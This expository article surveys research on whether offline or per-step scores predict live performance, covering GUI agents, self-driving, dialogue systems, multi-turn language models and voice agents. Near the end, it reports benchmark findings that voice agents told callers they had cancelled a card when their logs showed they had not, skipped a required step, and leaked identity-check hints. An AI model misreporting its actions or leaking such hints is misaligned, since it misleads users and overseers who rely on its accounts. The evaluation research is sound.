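Wang and colleagues expected scores on recorded steps to track live performance best under a tight step limit, because an agent with few steps has little chance to recover from errors. Their figures are consistent with this. When the limit rose from 15 to 50 steps, OpenAI CUA gained 5.3 points and OpenCUA-7B gained 3.8, which widened a gap between the two agents that scores on the recorded steps had not predicted.

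Scores on narrower tests were a poorer guide to performance on live tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was about as good as the smaller OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B at finding a described item on the screen, scoring 46.5% against 45.7% on one test and 87.0% against 88.5% on another. Yet it never completed more than 3.9% of the live tasks, while the smaller model completed 23.0%. To complete a task, an agent also has to know when to press a button it has found.

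Live scores are also noisy, which limits how closely any recorded score can track them. OpenCUA ran one agent 16 times on the same tasks with random sampling turned off. A single run completed 20.1% of the tasks, but the agent completed 38.6% in at least one of the 16 runs. The starting states differed only in details such as the date, but these differences led the agent to take different actions.

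### Agents that did better live

*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 109 recorded tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, averaging five steps each. In the replay, an agent passed a task only if it matched every recorded action, while in the live version it could take any route. Agents completed more tasks live than in the replay.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Whole recordings matched | Live tasks completed |
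|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

For five steps, p^t gives 28%, 39% and 42%, close to the replay results. The live results are higher for all three agents. Zeng and colleagues explain that a live agent can go back and correct a wrong step, whereas a single mismatch in the replay fails the whole task. Live agents can also succeed by valid routes that nobody recorded.

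The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests differed in other ways. Zeng and colleagues dropped 23 tasks from the live version because of problems such as app logins, and those tasks may have been harder than average. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the live runs had succeeded, and it may have counted some failures as successes. The live UItron agents also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning that the replayed ones lacked. That extra training cannot explain the result for UI-TARS, an outside model that did not receive it and improved the most.

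In the *DigiData* phone tests from the first section, too, many of the mismatches must have been harmless or repairable. With 72.8% step accuracy, the best agent would complete about 5% of tasks of average length if mismatches were independent and each one caused the task to fail. It actually completed 47.3% of its live goals. Clustered errors could explain part of the difference, but not all of it.

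### Self-driving cars

Early self-driving research cast doubt on the usual open-loop score, displacement error, which is the distance between the software's path and the recorded one, either averaged along the way or measured at the end. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the results. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving. The method that led the open-loop ranking in that year's nuPlan competition drove poorly when it controlled the car. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues equalled the best open-loop scores on a standard data set using a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other vehicles.

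*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten methods for predicting where other road users will go. The tests ran in a simulator with dense traffic and used two planners, the programs that choose the car's actions. The methods' accuracy on fixed recordings did not correlate strongly with driving performance, measured by safety, speed and smoothness.

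Tran and colleagues' main explanation is that a car's predictions change the traffic around it. A car that predicts its neighbour will yield will pull out, and the neighbour will then brake or swerve. In a recording, the neighbour does the same thing regardless of the prediction. When they measured accuracy during simulated driving instead, it correlated strongly with driving performance. Computing speed also mattered. A replay has no time limit, but during driving a slow predictor can leave the planner too little time to act, even if its predictions are accurate.

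Newer open-loop tests no longer require the software to copy the human driver. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan against rules. It multiplies together a score for avoiding collisions, a score for staying on the road, and a weighted average of scores for progress, safe distances and comfort. Any safe and useful path can score well, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths, and the software never has to continue from where its plan would have taken it.

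Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes where traffic reacts to the car. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the eight methods with complete data on both. They also report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and a stricter version of the closed-loop score, using seven methods, but the seven pairs of figures in their paper give −0.14. A useful error measure should have a strongly negative correlation with the closed-loop score, and with so few methods, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero.

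Only three methods appear in both comparisons. Of these, UniAD had the smallest displacement error, followed by Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, but the order was reversed on NAVSIM and in closed-loop driving.

Despite a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results, NAVSIM put three of the 28 pairs of methods in the wrong order. DriveSuprim came first on NAVSIM but second in closed loop, behind SparseDriveV2. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, despite having the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

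Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which they say brought penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because in their own NAVSIM results SafeDrive scored higher for progress than either of the two methods that overtook it. They also explain that the version of Bench2Drive scoring used in this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of subtracting it from the driving score. SafeDrive may instead have handled reactive traffic less well, or had an unlucky run. Scores for one method can vary by about five points between runs, and the differences behind the three reversals were six to ten points.

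Eight methods are also too few to show how well NAVSIM would rank a new one. The methods differ in sensors, training data and size, so a generally stronger system could do well on both tests even if NAVSIM can't detect small improvements to a single method.

### When recorded steps are a good guide

The evidence favours open-loop tests that accept every reasonable action. AgentNetBench and NAVSIM both come much closer to this than a test with a single correct answer, and both produced rankings close to those from live tests. But nobody has scored the same agents on the same recordings with one accepted action and then with several, so it's hard to say how much of the agreement comes from accepting more actions.

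Recorded tests can also mislead when their tasks differ from the intended use. *GUI-Libra* trained a version of its 3-billion-parameter agent that acted without first writing out its reasoning. Without the reasoning, step accuracy rose from 42.7% to 43.4% on recorded web tasks but fell from 55.8% to 48.7% on recorded phone tasks. Live success on phones fell from 25.2% to 12.2%. The phone recordings understated this drop, but a developer with only the web recordings would have seen a small improvement.

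Comparisons within one family of systems are probably safer than comparisons between unrelated designs. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a 2025 study at the self-driving company Waymo found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as researchers gave one type of model more data and computing power, but the relationship did not hold across different types of model. Even within a family, training directly on the matching score can weaken the relationship, as it did in the *GUI-Libra* runs without a penalty.

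Short tasks and tight step limits help too, since they leave less room for errors to spread or for agents to repair them. For a five-step phone task, a developer can reasonably use a good open-loop test to discard weak candidates before running the rest live. The test is much less useful for judging a change meant to help an agent notice and undo its mistakes on long tasks, because the recordings rarely contain those mistakes, so even a large improvement might not raise the score.

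## Did better dialogue components make better dialogue systems?

Dialogue researchers used recorded tests long before anyone tested agents on recorded phone screens. They split a booking assistant into modules, scored each module on recorded conversations, and mostly assumed that good modules would make a good assistant. In 2020, a group from Tsinghua University and Microsoft tested that assumption by putting the modules together. The higher-scoring module was sometimes the better choice, but sometimes it made the assistant fail more often than a lower-scoring one did.

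### Four modules and their scores

Suppose a user types, "I'd like a cheap Japanese restaurant in the centre." In the classic design, an *understanding* module labels the user's intent (finding a restaurant) and the details (price, food and area). A *state tracker* keeps a list of everything the user has specified so far. A *policy* uses that list and a database to choose the next action, such as offering a restaurant or asking for a booking date. A *wording* module turns that choice into a sentence.

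Researchers scored understanding by F1, which combines the share of a module's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it found. They scored trackers by *joint goal accuracy*, the share of turns at which every value on the list matches the annotators' record. They scored policies by whether each reply offered a suitable place and gave the information requested. They scored wording by BLEU, a metric from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences a sentence shares with one that a person wrote.

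Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* that these tests were usually open-loop, a format that hides errors made in earlier turns.

### Sixteen assembled systems

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues built 16 complete assistants from published modules. Four kept all the modules separate, ten merged some of them into one model, and two were end-to-end models that produced a reply directly from the conversation. All 16 were trained on MultiWOZ, a dataset of about 10,400 conversations on subjects such as restaurants, trains and tourist attractions.

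Each assistant then worked through the same 1,000 goals with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user's part. A goal might be to find a Japanese restaurant in the centre and get its phone number. The assistant succeeded only if, within 20 turns, it offered a place that met every constraint and answered every request.

The best assistant completed 80.9% of the goals. It combined an understanding module built on the language model BERT with hand-written rules for tracking and policy, and its wording module reused sentences from the MultiWOZ conversations. The assistants with merged modules and the two end-to-end models each completed at most 48.5%.

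Four of the assistants differed only in their tracker. Two of those trackers also ran with LaRL, a learned model that chooses the action and writes the reply.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Goals completed, hand-written policy | Goals completed, LaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% | not tested |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% | 40.4% |
| MDBT | 15.6% | 18.8% | not tested |

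TRADE was more accurate than SUMBT, but the assistant using TRADE completed fewer goals than the one using SUMBT, with either policy. Gaps of that size would rarely occur by chance over 1,000 conversations. MDBT had the right list at fewer than one turn in six, yet the assistant using it did about as well as the one using COMER, the most accurate tracker.

Replacing the wording module produced a larger reversal. Takanobu and colleagues replaced the best assistant's module, which had a BLEU score of 33.1, with SCLSTM, a neural network that composes its own sentences and scores 51.6. The share of goals completed dropped from 80.9% to 43.0%, and the average conversation grew from about 7 turns to 13.

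### What the scores missed

The four trackers in the table also replaced the understanding module, producing the list of details directly from the user's words. That list has no place for intent. A user who asks the assistant to confirm a booking time adds nothing to the list, so the policy gets no signal that the user wants a confirmation. Takanobu and colleagues consider this the main reason all four assistants did so much worse than the one with a separate understanding module. LaRL takes the user's words as input as well as the list, which may be why both trackers did better with it. Joint goal accuracy measures only whether the list is correct, so it could not have revealed the problem.

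The paper suggests, but does not test, that errors in the MultiWOZ annotations may explain why TRADE did worse than SUMBT. Where the annotations are wrong, a tracker can gain accuracy by reproducing the errors. Lost intents don't explain the difference, since both trackers discard intents.

For the wording modules, the paper suggests that getting the details right matters more than a high BLEU score. A sentence can share most of its words with the human version and still leave out the phone number. SCLSTM's slot error rate, which measures missing or superfluous details, was 3.1%. The simulator may also have misinterpreted some of SCLSTM's sentences. The simulator was also built from MultiWOZ, so sentences taken from that collection may have been easier for it to interpret. People never tried the assistant with SCLSTM, so the study can't show whether they would have had trouble understanding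 it too.

### Where the rankings agreed

The BERT understanding module had a higher F1 than its rival MILU (86.2 against 83.3), and its assistant completed more goals (80.9% against 77.6%). The two end-to-end models also kept their order. Three models that combined policy and wording, all running with the same understanding module and tracking rules, had both a wording score and a success score:

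| Model | BLEU | Success on recorded turns | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRL | 12.8 | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| HDSA | 23.6 | 68.9% | 34.3% |
| MDRG | 18.8 | 61.0% | 19.2% |

BLEU ranked the best of the three assistants last, whereas the success score on recorded turns ranked all three correctly. Both metrics came from open-loop tests, but only the success score depends on whether the user got the right information. With only three assistants, the correct ranking could be luck. The success score also greatly overestimated how many goals each assistant would complete.

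It also didn't predict failure on longer tasks. In a test with 100 goals for each number of subjects, the LaRL assistant completed 55% of goals that involved one subject, such as trains, and none that involved three. The best assistant's completion rate fell only from 87% to 69%.

Takanobu and colleagues also had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five assistants and judge whether it had succeeded. The assistant that did best with simulated users also did best with people, but its success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%. The stronger end-to-end model fell from 48.5% to 23%, and LaRL with the BERT module fell from 47.7% to 23%. SUMBT with the hand-written policy scored about 27% with both simulated users and people, so it moved from last to second. Its lead of about 4 points over the next two could be chance, but it had trailed them by about 20 points with simulated users. The paper still recommends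 simulators for early development because human tests cost much more.

### Why averaging the turns fails

In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) at Amazon Alexa tested whether averaging the scores of individual turns is a good way to judge a whole conversation. They already had a model that estimates the probability that a reply is defective from the user's point of view.

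Komma and colleagues constructed an example in which a user asks where a package is, what is in it, and whether the assistant can send a notification when it comes. The assistant handles the first and last requests well, with defect scores of 0.05 and 0.01, but it answers the second by saying that it can't access the information, which scores 0.75. The average is 0.27, below the 0.5 cut-off for a defective conversation, so the conversation passes. They call the middle reply a *fatal turn*, a single turn that spoils the whole conversation. Each additional good turn would lower the average further and make the failure harder to detect.

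Averaging defect scores across turns can also cause a good conversation to be marked as a failure. In another constructed example, a user asks the price of milk and then the price of organic milk, and gets both answers. The turn model gives the first reply a defect score of 0.90, apparently because it misclassifies the follow-up question as a complaint. The second reply scores 0.20, so the average is 0.55, which is high enough for the conversation to fail.

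The study tested this on 714 real conversations that trained annotators had rated as a whole. Averaging the turn scores found 54% of the defective conversations. A model trained on ratings of whole conversations found 83%, with slightly more false alarms. It used information from the same turn-level model, but kept the highest value of each feature across the turns instead of the mean, so one bad turn could still stand out. A simpler fix, flagging a conversation if either the average or the last turn was bad, found 73%.

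The trained model's advantage over this simpler rule grew with conversation length. In conversations of up to three turns, the trained model had a 79% chance of rating a defective conversation as worse than a good one, against 76% for the rule. In conversations of seven or more turns, the figures were 84% and 69%, although the test contained only 30 conversations that long.

### Language models in longer conversations

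A single language model can now do the work of all four modules. Developers usually test such models by giving them one complete request and scoring the answer. For a long conversation, that score is a per-step metric and may not predict how well the model answers after several turns.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models the same questions twice, once with each question on its own and once with it at the end of a conversation on related subjects. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. The judge preferred GPT-5 Chat's answers to the reference 88.5% of the time on single questions and 83.5% of the time at the end of a conversation. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the only models that swapped places had been within two points of each other.

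However, the single-question score missed an improvement. Graf and colleagues further trained a version of the open model Olmo 3 on 10,000 synthetic conversations. Its score on single questions rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%, while its score late in a conversation rose from 10.0% to 24.1%. A developer who looked only at single questions might have discarded the change, especially since it also lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following.

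The final question in these conversations always contained everything the model needed, but people often reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by cutting complete requests into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

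The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, Python functions and database queries. When the models received all the pieces of a request in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the requests had lost little information. When a simulated user revealed one piece per turn, scores fell by an average of 39%, even though the models could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for their best attempt.

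Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, guessed the rest, and then relied on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing a model's own earlier replies from the conversation recovered part of the loss. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at each turn also helped, but didn't bring scores back to the single-message level.

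Models that scored higher when given a complete request in one message generally also scored higher when the request came in pieces over several messages. For the 13 models with results on all six tasks, the average scores in these two settings have a rank correlation of about 0.95. Single-message scores predicted results on individual tasks less reliably. On the task of writing calls to other programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8% with complete requests and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9%. When the requests came in pieces, Llama scored 45.5% and Gemini 36.3%.

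Speech systems show a similar reversal. Vesessook and Ruangtanusak (2026), in *SCB*, read arithmetic problems aloud to five systems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash audio model had the best score, 85.0%, when given each problem whole, but fell to 55.0% when the facts came over several turns. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. The paper doesn't report how many trials lie behind each figure, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

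Newer models lose somewhat less. Laban's team repeated the text experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Training can also help. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running summary of the conversation in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*. The training used only arithmetic problems, but it also improved the models' answers to questions about long documents.

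### Good conversations and unmet requests

AI judges that rate the quality of a conversation have largely replaced BLEU, and their ratings can mislead in much the same way. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each with three requests that needed outside tools such as a sports database. Each request was judged on whether it had succeeded, and the whole conversation was rated separately for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

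GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality rating but the second-lowest success rate, resolving 56.3% of requests. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh on quality and second on success. Across the nine models, the two rankings correlated at only 0.23. Efficiency accounted for more of the differences in the quality rating than any other criterion, and GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any model. A model's efficiency score rises when it makes fewer calls, whether it works efficiently or gives up too early.

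By contrast, the models ranked almost the same by success on individual requests as by success on all three, with a correlation of 0.97. Some agreement is inevitable, because a conversation with three successes also adds three to the count of individual successes. But the result matches the LaRL comparison, where whether a turn had met the user's request was a better guide than how well the reply read. The two success rates were again far apart, with the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolving 69.6% of requests but completing only 39.8% of conversations.

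These success figures also come from an AI judge, and the tools returned stored or simulated data. Gholami and colleagues found substantial agreement between the judge and people on success, but only moderate agreement on quality.

### A phone line that counts handled calls

Organisations that use a bot to answer the public often track *containment*, the share of contacts the bot handles without a member of staff. This share can include callers who gave up as well as callers who got an answer.

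The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, expanded the automated service on its national phone line in 2025. Automation handled 37% of calls that fiscal year, according to an inspector general's audit described in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Nearly 3 million callers a month used it, up from 300,000 a year earlier. The agency counts 90% of calls as resolved through self-service or callbacks, according to its *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements*.

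Between May and September, nearly 4 million people hung up on Social Security's automated phone system before they got help. *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025) describes a man who called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim, but could not reach a human. Callers who chose a callback waited an average of an hour and 51 minutes, and if the agency didn't get to them by the end of the day, it didn't call at all.

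The audit found that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that its phone service had improved overall. But Nextgov reports that the agency collects feedback on automated calls through an online form instead of surveying callers afterward. That makes it hard to tell how often the bot solved callers' problems.

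## Does a lower word error rate mean that a voice system does what was asked?

Before a phone bot can solve a caller's problem, it has to make out the words. Most voice agents are *cascades*, in which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model decides what to do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. As a formula, the recogniser's word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

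Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) gives the example of a user who says "I want to recognize speech" and a recogniser that writes "I want to wreck a nice beach". The recogniser replaced two of the five words and added two more, so the WER is 4/5, or 80%. Because added words count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%.

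The formula gives every word the same weight, so mishearing "seven" in the restaurant booking raised the error rate no more than dropping "a" did. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026), a paper on automatic speech recognition (ASR), uses the request "Set the temperature to 22." Transcribing "the" as "a" or "22" as "32" gives a WER of 20% in either case, but only the second error sets the thermostat to the wrong temperature.

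A low word error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a voice system will do what was asked on any one request. It could still be a good guide on average, since a recogniser that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer harmful ones.

### More word errors, fewer misunderstandings

*Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) reports an exception found at Microsoft. A recogniser combines the sound it receives with expectations about which words are likely to come next. The researchers ran one recogniser with two sets of expectations on 469 requests for travel information. One set came from three-word sequences in 5,798 earlier requests. The other came from a model of the requests, which covered the details each type needs, such as a departure city, and included ready-made grammars for cities and dates. The same understanding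 module then processed both sets of transcripts.

| | Word sequences | Model of requests | Correct transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 8.2% | 12.0% | – |
| Wrong type of request | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Errors in the details | 11.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The model of requests made more word errors than the version based on word sequences, but they were often harmless. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which still has the right city. The version based on word sequences turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the name of the airline.

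The advantage shrank when Wang, Acero and Chelba used a more accurate recogniser. The model of requests still had the higher WER (7.6% against 6.0%) and still misidentified fewer requests (3.8% against 6.8%), but its error rate on the details was almost the same (8.8% against 9.0%). The understanding module was also built on this model, so a different module might have benefited less. The method was impractical at the time because, even with the faster recogniser, it took about 180 times as long as the request.

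In calls with real people, WER weakly predicted success. Sanders and Le analysed 533 calls from 2000 and about 1,200 from 2001, in which paid volunteers planned trips with eight research systems. For each extra 10 points of WER, task completion was 9.1 points lower in the first year and 6.7 points lower in the second. Completion did not drop suddenly above any particular WER, and most calls with a WER of up to 50% succeeded. WER accounted for only 11 to 12% of the variation in completion between calls.

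Sanders and Le also tried giving more weight to errors in keywords such as cities, dates and airlines. They were surprised to find that the weighted error rate predicted success no better than the ordinary one. The two rates rose and fell together, so the weighting added little information. Callers also noticed and corrected misheard keywords, and these corrections worked better when the recogniser was accurate on all words. If an assistant acts immediately on a single command, the user has no chance to correct it first.

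### One wrong word at a time

SpeechEvalX, a test that Wang, Su and Xiong built, measures what happens without that chance. Of its 594 spoken requests, 540 require one action by an outside program and 54 require none. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a transcript of each request and had to produce the right call with the right values, or make no call if none was needed.

| Transcript | WER | Correct actions |
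|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

Ranking the three recognisers by WER gave the right order, although adjacent recognisers in the table differ by only eight to ten requests. The model got 17.7% of requests wrong even with a perfect transcript, so a better recogniser alone could not have fixed those errors.

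To find out which errors matter, the researchers made one-word changes to the correct transcripts of 210 of the requests. Each request received one change of every type in the table below, so the comparison holds the request and the number of errors constant. An action still counted as right only if it was what the speaker had originally wanted. A few edits turned a wrong action into a right one, and the net loss subtracts these.

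| Edited word | Actions broken | Actions fixed | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points |
| Word that signals the type of request | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points |
| Other detail | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points |

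The recognisers' own errors followed a similar pattern. The action failed for 48% of transcripts with a misheard negation, 34% of those with a misheard number and 9% of those with a misheard function word. However, these transcripts often contained several errors, and only 42 had a misheard negation.

The order of the losses is easier to trust than their size. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced the same order. But most number edits left the action correct, and the paper doesn't explain why. This is odd because the researchers chose numbers that corresponded to a value in the action, and in the thermostat example, changing such a number should always cause a failure.

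One proposed remedy for WER is to score how much an error changes the meaning. Kim, Arora and colleagues at Facebook proposed such a metric in *Semantic Distance* because WER measures only whether the words match literally. SpeechEvalX suggests that such metrics help but don't capture everything that makes an error harmful. Wang, Su and Xiong trained simple statistical models to pick out the edits that would make an action fail. Given one harmful and one harmless edit, a model that used only surface features, such as the number of changed words, ranked the harmful one higher 62% of the time. Adding two measures of meaning raised this to 70%, and adding the role of the edited word raised it to 78%. General measures of meaning probably miss some harmful edits because words like "22" and "32" appear in similar sentences, so the measures treat them as close.

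Synthetic voices spoke the SpeechEvalX requests, all in English, and each request needed at most one call. Both language models were small, and a larger one might treat a request for 32 degrees as a possible error. SpeechEvalX also checks only the call, so it can't show whether the room temperature would have changed.

Spoken sums of money caused similar problems in a more realistic setting. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that negotiate freight prices, using a program that played a haulier's recorded lines. Two were cascades with the same recogniser, one built with the software framework Pipecat and the other with LiveKit. Their WERs were 6.0% and 4.9%, but they misheard about 13% of the amounts. The third, GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that processes audio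 directly, had a WER of 1.5% and misheard 2.9%.

In one line, the haulier corrects himself from 18,000 pesos to 18,500. The recogniser usually dropped the "quinientos" (five hundred). Of the 12 cascade responses that showed which amount the agent had understood, 11 used 18,000. All seven such responses from GPT-Live used 18,500. One person recorded all the lines, and both cascades ran on default settings, so other voices or recognisers could give different results.

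### When errors do little harm

Context can make up for a poor transcript. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) tested how well four language models could summarise long conversations, answer questions about them or classify each utterance, using transcripts at seven levels of accuracy. The models' scores fell little until the WER passed a threshold that varied with the task and the model. When the researchers corrected one type of word at a time, correcting names usually helped most, while correcting verbs helped surprisingly little. Which model did best also depended on the WER. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries from accurate transcripts but the worst from very inaccurate ones.

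Word error rate (WER) can exaggerate the harm that transcription errors do to task success, as well as hide it. *RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten people telling an assistant what to do on real websites, and tested an agent based on GPT-4o on the recordings. To complete a task, the agent had to click in the right place at every recorded step. It completed 10.3% of the 107 tasks with correct transcripts and 8.4% with Whisper's transcripts, which had a WER of 1.4%. After the researchers added background chatter and typing noises, the WER rose to 28.1%, but task success fell only to 6.5%.

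Ye and colleagues think that the agent worked out garbled instructions from their context, which included the web page and a summary of the previous steps. The task scores are weak evidence for this, because the agent failed most tasks anyway and each drop amounts to only two tasks, though two out of nine is a sizeable proportion. Per-step accuracy could have fallen much further than the task scores, but the added noise lowered it only from 65.5% to 63.4%, so most instructions must have remained clear enough to follow.

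### Names, dates and codes

An agent may be able to use a web page to guess what "click the first one" means, but it can't use the page to recover a missing character in a confirmation code. One wrong character makes the code useless for finding a booking but barely changes the word error rate. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the recognisers separately on key entities such as confirmation codes, names, dates and identification numbers.

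Simulated callers phoned twelve voice agents with 213 tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and tried each task five times. A task counted as completed only if the organisation's database ended up in exactly the expected state. Across the seven agents that were cascades, key-entity accuracy had a linear correlation of 0.93 with task completion. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 in each of the three fields tested: airlines, healthcare staffing and IT support. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of key entities right completed 37% of their tasks, and the other cascades completed 60%.

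With only seven agents, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.6. The agents also used different language models, which also affect task completion. Two agents used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5%. The result also doesn't show that ordinary WER would have predicted completion less well.

Bogavelli and colleagues found better evidence that mishearing causes failures by changing the sound of the call in tests on 90 of the problems. In the cascades, a French-accented voice and coffee-shop noise each lowered task completion by an average of 10 points, and the two together lowered it by 19. Three agents that process sound directly, without a separate recogniser, lost less than 5 points on average even with both.

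The strong correlation in *EVA-Bench* can be reconciled with Sanders and Le's finding that keyword errors predicted success no better than ordinary WER. Sanders and Le were predicting the results of individual calls, which depend on much besides recognition. *EVA-Bench* compares averages over about a thousand calls per agent, so these other influences largely cancel out. Key-entity accuracy could therefore be a good way to choose a recogniser but a poor way to predict which calls will fail.

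### Failures outside the transcript

An agent can also transcribe a caller correctly and then not reply. The *EVA-Bench* agent with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 fell silent in 381 of its 1,065 calls. In 68% of these, the caller's last turn before the silence was fewer than five words, often to confirm something, as in "Yes, that's correct". Even if the recogniser missed every word of these replies, its WER would hardly change because they are so short.

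Agents that handled short replies well tended to stop responding after a caller spelled out a code, usually during identity verification. In the results, these silences can look like speech recognition errors. One cascade system verified the caller in 65% of all calls, but in 86% of the calls that ended properly.

Errors in the agent's speech are harder still to detect. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which had the highest task completion of the twelve, read out only nine digits of a ten-digit medical registration number. Another agent's synthesiser repeatedly pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX". In a cascade, the written reply can be correct while the spoken one is wrong. The database may also be correct, so an end-state check would pass even though the caller was given the wrong number. To catch these errors, Bogavelli and colleagues had an AI judge listen to the audio.

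An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash completed 67.4% of its tasks, but it replied late 97% of the time, after an average wait of 7.5 seconds. No agent tested scored above 50% on both accuracy and the caller's experience.

Bad timing can also change the result of a call. In a separate part of the Spanish freight study, the haulier sometimes spoke while the agent was talking. In one call, he had asked for 18,000 pesos, but the recogniser missed it. When the Pipecat agent began to say it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something, he said "ok", as people do to show they are listening. The recogniser transcribed the "ok" correctly, and the agent registered a deal at 16,500.

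An "ok" spoken while the agent was still talking closed the deal in three of 15 Pipecat calls, two of 15 LiveKit calls and none of the 15 GPT-Live calls. On Pipecat, the written log made the deal look legitimate because it contained the agent's whole message, including a final question about whether the haulier agreed, although the agent had spoken only the beginning.

Scoring a call properly may therefore require a record of both the conversation and the agent's actions. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scored 3,300 simulated calls to eleven voice agents for a fictional bank's card service by comparing each conversation with a log of the agent's database operations. The agents handled 63.1% of calls correctly, with individual scores from 43.0% to 71.0%.

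Some failures were not caused by misrecognised words. The lowest-scoring agent left 33 of its 300 calls unanswered because its speech synthesiser failed to start. Another agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log contained only the order. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 such mismatches between what an agent said and what it did among 1,290 failed checks. They counted only explicit cases, so the true number may be higher.

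Skipped steps and leaked information were more common in the scenarios designed to provoke them. The bank's rules required the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only one of 33 calls correctly. In another scenario, a caller who had failed the identity check tried to find out which answer was wrong, and the agents kept this secret in only 13 of 33 calls. In some of the other calls, the agent correctly refused to touch the account but still gave the caller information that would help them pass the check next time.

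*VAmoS Bench* used a single AI model as the judge without comparing its verdicts with human ones, and all the calls concerned one type of banking task. The scores also varied by up to 17 points when an agent repeated the same 100 scenarios, so small differences between agents mean little.

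## Do more accurate recommendations serve users better?

People who open a film or shopping site often ask for nothing in particular, so the site's recommender system, a program that chooses which items to show each person, has to predict what they would like. A tester can check whether an agent ordered the replacement bank card a caller asked for, but has no database to query to see whether the recommender predicted well.

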